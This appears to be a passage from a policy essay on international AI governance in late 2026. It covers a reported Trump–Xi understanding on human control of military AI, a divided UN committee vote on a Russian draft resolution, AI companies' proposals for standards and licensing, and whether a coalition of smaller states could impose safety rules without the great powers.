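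The clearest result so far concerns military use of AI. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The reported agreement goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

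The Chinese account is less detailed. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. EconoTimes notes that the Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism. The two leaders may well have agreed on the principle, but without a common text or a way to check compliance, each government can decide what counts as human involvement.

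Modest agreements between rivals have sometimes come shortly before bigger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their emergency hotline in June 1963, and in August they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect those tests from a distance, but they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. A ban on unlicensed training runs would be more like a ban on underground tests, since verifying it would require much closer access.

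Competition over chips continued throughout the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. An official who thinks this way will see a licence that slows American developers as a danger unless he is confident that it slows Chinese developers equally.

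Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's report on the agenda mentions tariffs and the trade truce.

### A divided vote at the UN

On 24 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes every UN member, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which follows the UN's press release. Russian reports such as РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) give 42 abstentions.

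Russia sponsored the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the draft's 13 points leave out military uses of AI. Governments would affirm the UN's central role in discussing AI, support its scientific panel and global dialogue, and call for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov said the draft was also meant to keep a few companies and states from monopolising AI.

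These accounts of the draft describe no limits on what a frontier developer may build. The draft was mainly about access to AI. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the states that voted for it.

Western states gave several reasons for opposing it. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before governments had properly discussed the subject. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural.

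Chumakov gave a different explanation, saying that some states did not want to prioritize helping developing countries or to express concern about the concentration of technology. He added that Russia had already removed the most contentious passages, after other delegations accused it of setting up parallel negotiations, quoting the dialogue's summary selectively and paying too much attention to open-source technology.

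Both accounts are probably partly true. The American complaint was about substance, so procedure can't be the only explanation. But Mexico, which voted for the draft, also asked states to respect the mandates that the General Assembly had given the panel and the dialogue, so worries about procedure were not just a Western excuse. The text may also have lost some votes because of who sponsored it.

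The table shows how some important states responded to the September Call and the Russian draft.

| State | September Call | Russian draft |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not on the list | Objected |
| China | Not on the list | Voted for |
| India | Not on the list | Voted for |
| Japan | Not on the list | Voted against |
| United Kingdom | Not on the list | Said it lacked consensus |
| France | Not on the list | The EU objected |
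| Germany | Signed | The EU objected |
| Canada | Signed | Objected, mainly on procedure |
| Norway | Signed | Voted against |

Norway's prime minister heads the list of people who asked the UN to explore a new institution, but two months later Norway voted against a draft affirming the UN's role in AI. Votes against the draft therefore don't show that those states oppose international oversight. Nor do votes for it show support for a licence, because a government that wants more digital sovereignty may not want an outside body deciding which models its companies can build.

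Poorer countries also differ among themselves. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for the least developed countries to participate properly in the next global dialogue. A licensing body would be far more expensive to follow than an annual meeting, and a state that can't afford to send experts would have little idea how to use its vote.

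The General Assembly's plenary is due to take up the draft in December. The plenary has the same members as the committee, so it will probably approve the text by a similar margin, but the resolution still won't be binding. A treaty would need wider support. International conferences adopt treaty texts by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, unless they agree on another rule. Abstentions don't count, so the draft would have needed 91 of the 136 votes cast, but it got 79. Even if a treaty had been adopted, the 57 states that voted against the draft could have declined to join.

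### What would the companies accept?

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also spoke at the Security Council in September. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards* (Swartz, 2026) reports that both called for global safety standards and warned that the risks now required governments to act. That position put them at odds with their own government. But supporting global standards doesn't mean supporting mandatory licensing, and the leaders of the big American developers want different things.

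OpenAI favours common standards without mandatory licences, so developers would know what good practice was but wouldn't have to wait for approval. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a body to set them. A global licence could build on such standards, because an authority needs written tests before it can judge applications. The seabed regime shows how badly that process can stall when the rules aren't ready.

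Accounting offers an encouraging precedent. A private foundation based in the United States and London writes the International Financial Reporting Standards, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require most of their listed companies to use them. The foundation cannot punish anyone, and the standards bind companies because national law requires them. The United States still uses its own standards for domestic companies, but this hasn't stopped the system from working elsewhere. An AI standard could spread the same way if each government made it a condition of its own licence. But frontier developers would have most of the expertise and might write standards that they already meet.

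Amodei wants a federal agency that could block dangerous models. This is the closest any of the companies' proposals comes to a licensing authority. The agency wouldn't be international, but it would give the United States the kind of national regulator that certified-state licensing needs. Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden of proof on the government, but Congress could later shift it to developers without creating a new agency.

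Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits on capability. If every developer respected the same limit, none would fall behind by stopping there. A licensing authority could refuse to permit training beyond that limit, but it would first need a way to measure capability in advance.

Companies that set the limit without government involvement might also get into legal trouble, because competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. A court might not accept safety as a defense. Governments could remove this risk by imposing the limit or expressly permitting the agreement, so even a scheme that begins with voluntary restraint may need government action fairly early.

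Together, these ideas would provide a standard, a national agency to enforce it and a point at which to stop. They leave out the part that the US government rejects, an international body with authority over that agency. All the ideas also come from people at American and British laboratories, and a Chinese developer has no obvious reason to accept a capability limit that its American competitors chose, perhaps at a level they had already reached.

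The companies' support still helps. Politicians often resist regulation because the industry says it would be ruinous, and that argument is harder to make when the largest developers are asking for rules. But executives can change their minds, as Altman did about licensing.

### Could the others start without them?

If neither Washington nor Beijing will join, a coalition of other states could make access to their markets conditional on developers meeting its safety rules, as LaForge and Orr propose. This would be a version of the market-access club without the two largest AI powers.

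The size of the coalition would matter a great deal. By IMF estimates for 2025, the 20 countries that signed the September Call account for about 15% of world output. If all the other EU members joined, the share would rise to about a quarter.

Suppose again that Halden expects to earn $10 billion worldwide and would have to spend $1 billion to comply. If its earnings in each country are proportional to output, the 20 countries are worth $1.5 billion to it, so it complies. But Americans probably spend more on AI than their share of world output would suggest. If the 20 countries accounted for only 8% of Halden's earnings, or $800 million, it would do better to leave. If the whole EU joined, the coalition's share of Halden's earnings could be little more than half its share of world output and Halden would still do better to comply. A coalition without France and Italy would therefore take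 a considerable risk.

Chips could give the coalition a second source of pressure, but most of the important suppliers are not in it. Of the five economies that could start an agreement to control advanced chips, only the Netherlands signed the Call, and it is very unlikely to act on its own in using its chip-making machines to pressure American developers.

The coalition would also have little control over models that anyone can download. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so a badly designed rule might shut out the most capable American services while people kept using unlicensed Chinese models. To avoid this, members would also have to ban their businesses from using unlicensed open models, and enforce that ban in thousands of offices.

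American retaliation is likely, judging by the disputes over the global minimum tax and digital rules. The coalition's penalty would fall on a handful of developers, but a tariff could hit every exporter in the coalition. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra 5% tariff on those goods would come to more than €26 billion a year if trade stayed the same. Carmakers and drug companies would pay much of that, though they have no part in the dispute.

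Washington could also induce members to leave one at a time. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, and 11 of the 20 signatories belong to NATO and rely on American protection. Washington might offer a country a tariff exemption, or early access to new models, in return for leaving. The June export controls on Anthropic's models suggest that the United States could also cut off the coalition's access to American models before the coalition could exclude anyone.

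The coalition could make retaliation less likely by applying the same tests to its own developers, such as Cohere in Canada and, if France joined, Mistral AI. Washington would then find it harder to call the rules disguised protectionism. Members could also begin with government purchases, by agreeing that no ministry will buy a frontier model that has not passed an independent test. This would give developers less reason to comply than closing the market to untested models would, but it would also be much less provocative.

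The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows the promise and the weakness of starting without the great powers. More than 160 states joined it, although the United States, China and Russia stayed out. But Estonia, Latvia and Finland left around the turn of 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never given up its own mines. All three signed the September Call, but they might leave an AI coalition for the same reason if its rules seemed to hold them back while a hostile neighbour developed AI without limits.

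Most members would feel this temptation less, since they have no frontier developer to hold back. For the same reason, the coalition would do little about the most dangerous training runs. But it could make tested models the norm in its own markets, train evaluators and write rules that larger states might adopt later.

### The deadline at the end of 2026

In September 2025, experts and former leaders called on governments to agree on global red lines for AI by the end of 2026. They wanted the limits to be operating by then, with strong means of enforcement.

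By early December, governments had not agreed on any such limits. The September Call refers to capability thresholds but doesn't specify them. Neither the Paris declaration nor the White House accord sets binding limits.

The understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen is closest in form to a red line, because it sets out something AI must never do. If his account is right, the two most important governments have accepted that AI should not start a major military operation by itself. But the understanding is only bilateral and has no published means of verification. It also does not cover the civilian dangers that worried many signatories of the 2025 call, such as models helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping their developer's control.

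In November António Guterres asked for a shared framework within a year, which in effect set a new target date of late 2027. By then Britain will have held the G20 presidency for most of a year, and the UN's second global dialogue will have met in New York. The G20 includes the United States and China but works by consensus, so Burnham could get an agreement there only on terms that Trump and Xi would both accept.
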